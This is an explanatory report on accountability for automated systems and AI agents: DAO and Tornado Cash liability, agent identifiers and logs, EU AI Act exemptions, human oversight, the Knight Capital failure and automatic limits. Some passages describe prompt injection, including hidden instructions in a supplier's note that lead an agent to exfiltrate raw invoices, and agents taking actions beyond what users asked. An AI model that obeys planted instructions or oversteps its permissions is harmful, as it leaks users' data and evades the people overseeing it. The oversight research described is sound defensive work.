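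Private claimants have since tried to hold members directly liable. In March 2023 a federal court in San Diego allowed victims of a theft from the same software to argue that the token holders were business partners, each of whom could owe the whole loss. In November 2024 a court in San Francisco let a similar claim proceed against large investors in another organisation, Lido DAO. Both rulings were preliminary and did not decide whether anyone had to pay. Wyoming lets such associations of people obtain legal personality and protect their members from personal liability, though the members can still answer questions.

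Tornado Cash is a harder case because part of it has no operator. It mixes users' deposits of digital currency so that outsiders cannot tell whose money comes out. In 2020, its developers gave up the power to change its main smart contracts, in a procedure involving more than a thousand volunteers. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, saying criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. Six users, including Joseph Van Loon, challenged the sanctions.

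The relevant statute lets the government block property in which a foreign person or organisation has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody could own them, control them or keep others from using them. It left updating the law to Congress. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and the following month a judge in Texas barred it from enforcing them again.

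Prosecutors charged the developers instead. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a jury in New York convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and evading sanctions.

Making the code a legal person would have added little in either case. The CFTC could already sue Ooki DAO's members as a group. A court could in theory declare Tornado Cash's contracts a legal person and rule against them, but the money they hold belongs to users, and the contracts would keep running as before because nobody can change them.

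People can still ask the developers why they gave up control. As with Königs's engineer, the loss of control does not excuse the decision that led to it. The developers had a respectable reason, since users need not trust an operator who might freeze or steal their deposits. A law could require anyone who releases software that handles other people's money to keep some means of stopping it, but that power would also create a risk. In the theft behind the San Diego lawsuit, an attacker tricked a developer and obtained the keys that controlled bZeroX's old software, costing its users about $55 million.

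## Identifying agents and recording what they do

The blockchain behind Tornado Cash keeps a permanent, public record of every deposit and withdrawal. It identifies users only by long strings of characters, so investigators can see every action but often do not know who took it. A company that runs AI agents may have the opposite problem, because it knows whose agents they are but has no usable record of what they did.

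### Four kinds of record

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to book business trips. The agent passes a hotel booking to a second agent, which belongs to a reservations firm. The second agent confuses two guests with the same surname and cancels a stranger's room.

Several records could help to sort this out. An *inventory* is an organisation's list of the agents it runs, what each may do and who is in charge of it. An *identifier* is a mark on an action, such as the cancellation request, that ties it to a particular agent and so to the agent's operator. A *log* is a chronological record of what an agent did and what information it had. A *public register* is a list that outsiders can consult to see which systems are in use.

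| Record | What it could show here | Who needs it most | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The reservations firm runs an agent that can cancel bookings | The operator, and auditors checking that somebody supervises the agent | Whether the agent cancelled this room |
| Identifier | That agent sent the cancellation | The hotel, and a regulator comparing complaints from several hotels | Why it did so |
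| Log | The agent matched guests by surname alone | Engineers, auditors and investigators | Whether anyone will put it right |
| Public register | The firm uses such an agent, and how to contact the firm | The stranger, journalists and researchers | Anything about this cancellation |

A firm that claims to "track" its agents may mean any of these. The operator needs the inventory first, because it cannot supervise an agent it has forgotten. With a list of every agent able to delete live systems, and the rules for each, Amazon might have noticed in time that its two-person approval rule did not cover its coding agent Kiro.

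Outsiders can compile inventories too, though mostly from what companies disclose. The 2025 AI Agent Index, by a group of academic researchers, documented 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with developers. It found that most developers shared little about safety, evaluations or effects on society. An index like this helps a buyer or legislator compare products, but it would not help the stranger whose hotel booking was cancelled find out which firm's copy of a product cancelled it.

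### Tying an action to an agent

An identifier can be as simple as an extra line in the request that an agent sends to a hotel's booking system. A picture would carry a watermark instead, which a determined user may be able to remove. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) discusses these options, as well as who can see the identifier and how specific it is. An identifier showing only that an AI agent is involved would let the hotel ask for confirmation before it cancels a room. To find the firm responsible, the hotel needs an identifier for the particular running copy, because copies of the same agent can have different users, tools and instructions.

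The identifier could also link to what Chan and colleagues call an agent card. This might list the underlying model and its test results, the tools and permissions of this copy, and the people and companies behind it. Chan and colleagues give the example of a regulator that receives reports of an agent running financial scams. If the transactions carry an identifier, the regulator can look up the card and ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down.

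Somebody has to connect the agent to a person or company that can answer for it. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call this identity binding. It means verifying who someone is, then linking that identity to the agent or its actions. The name need not be public. Anyone can write down a car's number plate, but usually only the authorities can look up the owner. Similarly, a trusted intermediary could hold the names of those responsible for agents and release them when a victim has a claim.

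This would work best for mistakes by ordinary businesses, which have little reason to hide. A fraudster can download a model and run an agent on a private computer, where no company would attach an identifier. The 2024 paper suggests that cloud providers might notice very large deployments, but they would probably miss small ones. Hotels could refuse requests from agents without identifiers, but the 2025 paper points out that a service that also deals with people and ordinary programs may struggle to tell which visitors are agents.

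Identifiers also create risks. Criminals could steal one and act in its owner's name. If records of an agent's activity leaked, attackers could use them to pick out valuable targets and learn which websites the agent often visits, then plant malicious instructions on those sites.

An identifier can also carry certificates, such as a statement that the agent deletes personal data after use. The value of a certificate depends on who checks it. TRUSTe, later TrustArc, sold privacy certificates to websites and often skipped the checks it advertised. According to research that the 2025 paper cites, websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without. The same could happen with agents, because operators with something to hide have the most to gain from a certificate that is easy to get.

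### Following a permission across organisations

In the hotel example, the employee gave permission to one agent and a different organisation's agent used it. Tracing the permission requires each organisation to pass on evidence of what it received. This could work as follows:

1. The employee authorises the travel agent to book a room in Lyon for up to €200 a night. Her company's software issues a token, a piece of digitally signed data that names her, the agent and these limits.
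2. The travel agent hands the task to the reservations firm. A new token names the firm's agent as the one now acting, the travel agent as the one before it, and the employee as the person they act for. Its limits are no wider than those of the first.
3. The hotel checks the signature and the limits before it changes anything, and stores the token's number with the change.
4. When the stranger complains, the hotel looks up the number and can follow the chain back through the firm to the company.

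Here the check in the third step should have prevented the harm, because the employee authorised a booking, not a cancellation. If the cancellation went through, either the hotel did not check the limits or the firm's agent used broader access of its own. The fault probably lies with the hotel in the first case and with the firm in the second.

Many websites already use a standard called OAuth to let one service act for a user on another without learning her password. An ordinary OAuth token belongs to a single service, so, as Chan and colleagues note, it cannot link an agent's actions across services or link the agent to the helpers it creates. An extension called OAuth Token Exchange, published in 2020, can identify the current actor and list earlier ones. But the earlier actors are listed for information only, and the recipient must not consider them when deciding whether to allow a request.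 The list is also lost at the first organisation that doesn't pass it on.

Standards bodies are now trying to adapt such tools. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on how existing identity standards might apply to agents. Getting identifiers adopted is harder than inventing them, because an identifier is useful only if other organisations recognise it. A firm can benefit from a better log even if no other firm has one, so logs are likely to improve faster than identifiers.

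Even an unbroken chain shows only what the employee's token allowed, which may be more than she intended. If she had asked the agent to "sort out" her trip and the company's software had turned this into permission to book and cancel, every check would still have passed.

### What to log and who may read it

A log must contain enough information to explain a decision as well as record it. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the example of a bank that scores a payment's risk at 0.72. The bank reviews only payments that score 0.75 or higher, so it approves this one, which turns out to be fraudulent. A log that records only "approved" is little use to the investigator, who needs the score, the threshold, the version of the model and the reason for setting the threshold at 0.75.

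Solozobov compares several types of system against a six-part record covering a decision's context, logic, links with other systems, quality, human overrides and timing. He finds that software with fixed rules can supply five of the six parts almost automatically, while AI agents cannot fully supply any. The comparison is theoretical and untested, and it seems too pessimistic about a single agent, whose requests and timing are easy to record. It is more convincing about long chains like the hotel booking, where each firm holds only part of the evidence.

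The fragments also record different things. The reservations firm's log can show what its agent read and planned, while the hotel's log shows what changed, so an investigator needs both. Chan and colleagues add that some harms appear only when someone combines many logs from a long period. If an agent hires staff for a company, a bias against some applicants may not be noticeable for years, and by then the company may have replaced the agent and deleted its records.

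However, long and detailed logs threaten privacy. If people use agents to shop, write letters and manage their health, the logs also record those parts of their lives. Some business customers therefore pay for services that promise not to keep logs, although in 2024 Google could still keep them for 72 hours under its version of this promise.

Chan and colleagues suggest varying how many records each reader gets and how detailed they are. A researcher might receive only totals, while an auditor might receive records without names. An investigator could request a named person's records after showing a compelling need, perhaps to an independent adjudicator. American futures regulators already do something similar by collecting identifying information on traders above a certain size. This seems better than choosing one level of secrecy for everybody, although it depends on the adjudicator being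 willing to refuse requests.

Chan and colleagues also separate logging from real-time monitoring, in which software checks an agent's actions as they happen and may store nothing. Monitoring can enforce a clear rule, such as a spending limit, without accumulating records about the user. It works less well in the hiring example, where no single decision breaks a rule.

### When a record stands in for accountability

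A company could have excellent logs and still leave the stranger without a room or a reply. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that AI agents make this more likely, because people use an agent so that they can stop watching it. The work of checking then moves to the software around the agent, which sets its permissions, records its actions and can stop it. If that software does little except record, the user has to find and prove the mistake afterwards, often too late to undo it. The operator still saves time, but users and third parties do the checking. Shi and DiFranzo call this the reduced-supervision paradox.

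To see how much of this machinery is publicly visible, they examined 63 documents about agents and related systems: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They recorded whether each document clearly showed a function, partly showed it, left it unclear or omitted it.

| Function | Clearly shown | Partly shown | Both together |
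|---|---|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Monitoring or a trace of its actions | 37 | 23 | 60 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 46 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 29 |

The checkpoint could involve a person or an automated test. No document about an actual agent clearly showed how people could challenge an action. The only document that did was a general paper on designing AI that people can contest.

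The size of the gap depends heavily on where the line is drawn between "clearly" and "partly". If partial descriptions count, 46 documents described a checkpoint and 60 described a trace. A single coder drew the line by judgement, with no second person's coding for comparison. Even when partial descriptions count, fewer than half of the documents described any way to challenge an action.

Many of the documents describe research systems, including agents that work in a simulated office or airline, where no real person could complain. Shi and DiFranzo did not mark the question of challenges as "not applicable" for any of the 63, so some of the low count may reflect the purpose of research papers rather than neglect by companies. The 17 other sources showed a similar pattern, with 11 clear on tools, nine on traces, one on checkpoints and none on recovery, though the group is small.

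Shi and DiFranzo are careful about most of this. They chose documents with plenty of technical detail instead of drawing a representative sample, and they say that the counts measure public visibility, not how often companies have these controls or how well the controls work. The warning that companies or users may treat logs as a substitute for accountability is plausible, but the audit does not show that they do, because it studied neither group.

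Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada is a good example. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's reply but received no money until a tribunal ordered the airline to pay. The screenshot gave the tribunal, the "forum" in Bovens's terms, something to judge but could not take its place.

Shi and DiFranzo propose tracing each important action through seven stages: who permitted it, what the agent did, what trace remains, where someone could have stopped it, who checked it, how to repair it, and how to challenge it. A read-only search would need few of these stages, while a payment might need them all. They also want people affected by an action to get a reference number for it. The stranger could then ask about the cancellation without knowing that an agent was involved or seeing another guest's data. This is probably their most useful idea, and it would cost little where firms already keep logs.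 However, it needs a named organisation that must answer queries about the number, and the hotel is the obvious choice because the stranger already deals with it.

### Critical infrastructure in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires some of this record-keeping. "High-risk" AI systems must keep logs, and their providers must register most of these systems in an EU database. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI in critical infrastructure (digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity), but only if the AI is a "safety component".

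The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explain what that term means. According to a law firm's summary, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a system must directly protect the infrastructure against physical harm, for example by detecting danger or limiting damage. Systems that only improve performance, efficiency or cost do not qualify, and neither do those used solely for cybersecurity. The organisation using the system must also have been formally designated a critical entity by its government.

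The examples show how fine the distinction can be. A system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, while one that analyses traffic flow without directly changing anything is not. A system that looks for anomalies in an electricity grid's load is also high-risk, but one that forecasts demand to run the grid more efficiently is not, provided other systems handle safety.

The European Commission treats software that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre as a safety component under the AI Act, but not software that optimises the network. AWS's Planner and Enactors would almost certainly fall outside this definition, even if such simple programs counted as AI, because they kept a service running rather than protecting a building. A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, supports the Commission's reading by describing safety components as things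 that infrastructure does not need in order to function. An outage like the one in October 2025 could therefore shut down thousands of services without involving anything the Act treats as a safety component.

There is a reasonable defence of this exclusion, since the Act is mainly about health, safety and fundamental rights, and other EU laws deal with outages and cyberattacks. The exclusion may also be less complete than it looks. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* describes a second route in the guidelines, under which a system can be a safety component, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger people or property. An optimiser that could black out a hospital might qualify, though the examples for infrastructure emphasise direct protection.

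The classification can also change while the software stays the same. A system that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance is not high-risk if separate safety systems remain in operation. If the operator later removed those systems to save money, the same program might become the main protection against an explosion. An inventory should therefore record what else protects the pipeline, or the operator may not notice that its legal duties have changed. The developer may not know either, because operators need not tell AI suppliers about their own designation as critical. Operators can instead use their purchasing documents to require compliance with the high-risk rules.

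The guidelines were still a draft on the Commission's help site for the Act in September 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) explains that even a final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Under this year's amendment, the rules for infrastructure and the other listed areas apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. McCann FitzGerald says systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. Control systems often stay in service for decades, so a private grid company could run an exempt one for a long time.

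### Exemptions for systems that qualify

Infrastructure systems that count as high-risk are exempt from several duties that would let outsiders learn about them. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 49* requires them to be registered "at national level" instead of in the EU database. It does not specify whether the public can consult the national registers.

The right to an explanation has a similar exception. The European Commission's *Article 86*, also as amended, lets people seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system ask the organisation using it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but excludes infrastructure systems.

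Suppose an AI system cuts off the electricity to a street, and a resident who relies on a breathing machine wants to know why. If the system was protecting the grid from damage, it is probably a safety component and the exception in Article 86 applies. If it was only optimising the supply, it is probably not high-risk, so the article doesn't apply. In either case, the resident has no right to an explanation under Article 86, though other laws or her supply contract may give her one.

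The third exception concerns impact assessments. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights before they use it. The wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* excludes infrastructure from this duty too. National governments may be able to fill this gap, since *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the duty is a minimum standard and that member states can demand more from public bodies.

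### The case for secrecy

At least some of these exemptions probably exist for security reasons. A public list of the AI systems that protect power stations and water supplies would help an attacker choose a target. If many operators used the same supplier, an attacker might be able to exploit one flaw in its product against all of them. Detailed explanations could also be dangerous, because someone who learned exactly which readings make a system shut down a line might be able to fake them.

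This is a good argument for keeping technical details from the public, but it does not justify keeping them from regulators. The Act could have treated infrastructure the way it treats AI systems for law enforcement, migration and border control, which also involve sensitive information. Article 49 requires those systems to be registered in a secure, non-public section of the EU database, where entries contain less information than usual and only the Commission and certain national authorities can read them.

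National registers have one security advantage, since someone who broke into one would not obtain the entries for all of Europe. But electricity grids and software suppliers cross borders. If the same faulty model were protecting substations in twelve countries, each authority might see only its own entry, and nobody would know how widespread the fault was. Authorities could reduce this problem by sharing product names and versions without revealing where the products are installed.

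Security is a weaker reason for refusing explanations to individuals. Article 86 requires only an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The grid company could tell the resident that software disconnected her street because a line was overloaded, that there was no record of her breathing machine, and how to add one. None of this would show an attacker how to overload the line. Where even a short explanation would be risky, a regulator could read the full log in private and tell her whether the company had followed its rules. Security is an even weaker reason for withholding impact assessments from the regulator, since an operator can show them to the regulator alone.

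## Human oversight and automatic limits

A regulator who reads a grid company's log can find out why software disconnected a street, but by then the street has lost power. To prevent the harm, someone has to step in while the software is running, or set a limit in advance that the software cannot exceed.

Human oversight works only if a person notices a problem, understands it well enough to choose a response, has a working way to stop or correct the software, and has the authority to use it. A night controller who has spotted a fault and is able to stop the software still cannot act if she needs permission from a manager who is asleep.

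Oversight takes three main forms, for which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual names:

| Form | What the person does | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approval ("in the loop") | Allows or refuses each action before it happens | Decisions come too fast, or there are too many to read |
| Monitoring ("on the loop") | Watches the software and intervenes in exceptional cases | The harm happens before the person can react |
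| Review ("over the loop") | Sets the goals and examines overall results afterwards | Nobody can undo the harm |

If a benefit agency's software makes a million decisions a day, about 350 officials would have to work eight hours without a break to spend ten seconds on each. Human approval is practical for only a small share of cases at that scale. People can monitor large numbers of decisions if a screen summarises them, but they can't react in time when the software acts very fast. A trading program that acts once a millisecond takes a thousand actions in the second or so that a person needs to respond to a warning. Reviewers can check a sample of decisions made at any speed, but only after they are made.

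### Why people make poor monitors

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described these difficulties in industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually includes taking over when the automation fails. But skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may have lost her skill by the time she has to take over. She also lacks a feel for what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get that feel.

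Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators of the most reliable systems may also need the most training, because they get the least practice.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is that companies install a computer because it decides better than a person, then give a person the "impossible task" of checking its decisions. "Impossible" seems too sweeping, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A dispatcher who couldn't plan the best routes for 500 vans can still see that the software has sent one to the wrong city. But the objection holds where wrong decisions are hard to tell from right ones.

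### The tendency to agree with the machine

People who could spot an error on their own may miss it once a machine has given them an answer. Psychologists call this automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong.

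The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment measures how people respond to advice presented as coming from an AI, not the safety of any product. A real product would presumably make fewer mistakes, but its users would have less reason to be suspicious.

Many governments rely on a human check to make automated decisions acceptable. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by software, but an agency can avoid the restriction by having an official sign the decisions. Others rely on officials to override the software's advice when they see fit. American judges have often overridden risk scores to detain people whom the scores favoured releasing, and they have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with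 the same score. A third group of policies calls for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Explaining the software's advice to officials is a popular suggestion, but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong advice more.

Green argues more broadly that a rule requiring oversight can make a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing, despite doubts about its accuracy, because judges could use their discretion. Green replies that if the score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, the doubts still matter. The rule also lets agency leaders blame someone junior, who becomes a moral crumple zone. He would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using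 it.

This is a convincing argument against buying a system one doesn't trust and hiring someone to watch it. Green goes further and argues that an agency should fix or stop using an algorithm that needs many overrides. But a good algorithm can lack information that an official has, for example that a claimant left hospital yesterday. Green himself cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

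### What people approve when AI agents ask

AI agents give people many more chances to make this mistake. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask most users to approve its actions one by one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off altogether.

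As people gain experience with an agent, they seem less willing to be asked for approval. An earlier study by Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while those who had used it 750 times did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. This is plausible, but people may also have more reason to interrupt an agent when nobody has approved its steps beforehand.

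To measure how well people review requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request (approving it had no effect). Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check, itself an AI classifier, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers stopped only six that the check would have let through, so using both would have caught 943.

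Anthropic was arguing for a change to its own product, and the testers would probably have been more careful if their own files had been at stake. The result also covers only dangerous commands, and users would switch off a check that blocked too many harmless ones. Still, the gap is so large that these limitations are unlikely to reverse it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking permission, which the study attributes to the hundreds of requests a session can produce. In 31, the permission request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

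Reviewing finished work is also difficult. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code was correct at four or five out of five. They spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, so careful oversight used up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

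Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people do better by setting rules in advance, when nobody is waiting for an answer. In the study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions. People who first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information blocked about 40 percent of these seven, compared with 59.6 percent for people who had to approve every action.

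They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions referred to them. Yan recruited some of this group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Some of these actions, such as ringing the airport to confirm a flight, may also have seemed helpful. But the experiment suggests that a rule protects people only if it settles in advance whether an action is allowed.

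### Where human checks do help

Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent showed them for whole tasks, compared with 3 percent of its requests for single actions. Many of the rejected plans were probably a matter of taste rather than danger, but the rejections show that users were reading the plans. A plan comes at a natural pause, and users can judge it against what they wanted. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) likewise did little live monitoring. They put effort into restricting the agent and revising its plans before it started.

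The content of an approval request matters too. Suppose someone asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, showed requests like this to 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions using one of four displays. Half of the requests were unsafe.

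| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

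People with the best display approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests as people with the worst. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance, so the extra information probably helped more than the way it was arranged. People also took longer with the improved display, and they still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a clearer display that helped 12 participants find an agent's errors faster. But it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

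People may also catch more errors just after they have seen a failure. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the result suggests that alertness fades quickly. When stopping does little harm, people can do well just by stopping whenever something looks odd. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised a web-browsing agent were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected.

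### How many decisions to check

An agency that cannot check every decision can check a random sample. Suppose one decision in 1,000 is wrong. Each check then has a 0.999 chance of landing on a correct decision, and the chance that *n* checks find no error is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. For 1,000 checks this comes to 0.37, so the reviewer will find at least one error 63 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance, the figure has to fall to 0.05:

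*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994

The reviewer would need about 3,000 checks if she recognised every error she saw, and about 7,600 if she recognised only 39 percent of them, the rate at which the programmers fixed hidden defects.

Checking a sample of decisions also finds only some of the errors. If the agency makes a million decisions a day and 1,000 are wrong, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three wrong ones. Somebody then has to work out what those three have in common and search for the rest.

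An agency needs far fewer checks to find errors if it knows where to look. Suppose all the errors concern the 1 percent of claimants who have two jobs, and one in ten decisions about these people is wrong. Checking 29 decisions within the group gives a 95 percent chance of finding an error. But the agency must first suspect that the errors involve people with two jobs, and random sampling is a slow way to discover this.

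### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost more than $460 million through 45 minutes of faulty trading. Reviewing a sample of its trades would not have prevented the loss.

Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg depended on a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

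In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was to begin on 1 August. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the router's eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work.

On the morning of 1 August, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and, without its counter, kept sending orders for each one indefinitely. Knight made 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

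Senior staff at Knight noticed a large position building up in one account when the market opened, but the account held trades from several sources, so they couldn't tell where the position came from. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic warnings, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Engineers then guessed, reasonably, that the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which set off Power Peg on those too. Knight had given them no guidance on when to disconnect the router.

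The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could stop an order. At that morning's average rate, the account would have passed the limit in about a second.

### Limits that act at machine speed

Bainbridge had argued almost thirty years earlier that if a process can fail within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If nobody can build a reliable automatic response, Bainbridge concluded, the process should not be built unless the consequences of failure are acceptable. The table lists the main kinds of limit and what each might have done for Knight.

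| Limit | What it does | At Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Order limit | Rejects an order that is too large or would take the firm past a set exposure | Would probably have stopped the router within seconds |
| Rate limit | Caps the number of actions in a given time | Would have slowed the losses, though a busy router needs a high cap |
| Circuit breaker | Pauses activity when a price or other measure moves too far | Could have paused some shares while the router traded others |
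| Stop function | Halts the software at once when a person or another program triggers it | Would have needed someone who knew when to use it |
| Staged release | Gives new software a small part of the work first | Knight installed the code in stages, but the orders that exposed the fault arrived only on 1 August |
| Reversible actions | Let people undo a mistake | Of little use, because share trades involve other parties who may already have relied on them |

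Requiring human approval only for irreversible actions is more promising for AI agents. Anthropic had an AI model classify nearly a million actions by agents, and only 0.8 percent, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. If that is roughly right, a person could approve just those actions and have time to read each request. However, software would have to recognise irreversible actions reliably, and a reversible action can still do harm before anyone reverses it.

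Stop functions are harder to use when agents pass work to one another. A company that halts its own agent does not halt another firm's agent that has already accepted the task. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, quote a practitioner who asked, "Where's the kill switch in the chain?" In their survey of 370 executives, 80.2 percent rated automatic blocks on agents that break company policy as critical or highly critical. The practitioner's question is a good one even though Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI.

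### Rules for automated trading

American law already required Knight to have automatic limits. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year.

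Knight had reviewed its compliance and concluded that it met the rule, but its staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" for complying. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under the rule (SEC, 2013). The case supports Green's worry about oversight that exists only on paper, and shows that it applies to automatic limits as well.

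The European Union's rules are more specific. Firms that trade by algorithm must limit the price, value and volume of orders before sending them, and must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. At Knight's average rate, about 7,400 trades would still have gone through in that time, so the alert cannot replace the limits. Firms must also have a control that switches a strategy off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff switches it back on. This seems sensible, because software can stop trading faster than a person could, and the decision to restart is less urgent.

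Exchanges have limits of their own, like the one that halted E-Mini trading for five seconds during the Flash Crash. American exchanges now pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7 percent, and again at 13 percent, unless it is late in the day. If it falls by 20 percent, they stop trading for the rest of the day.

### Who answers for a limit

A circuit breaker is also an algorithmic agent, because it stops trading or lets it continue without anyone's approval, and it can do damage. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused share trading after a 5 percent fall and closed the market after a 7 percent fall. It closed the market twice in its first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening. The regulator concluded that investors were rushing to sell before the next halt, and suspended the mechanism.

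Similarly, AWS's engineers had to switch off a safety response during the October outage because it was removing working capacity, and the company later announced a limit on how much such a response could remove. In both cases someone could examine the limit and change it. A limit with no operator who answers for it would be as bad as any other unaccountable program, and possibly worse, because people are reluctant to switch off anything labelled a safety measure.

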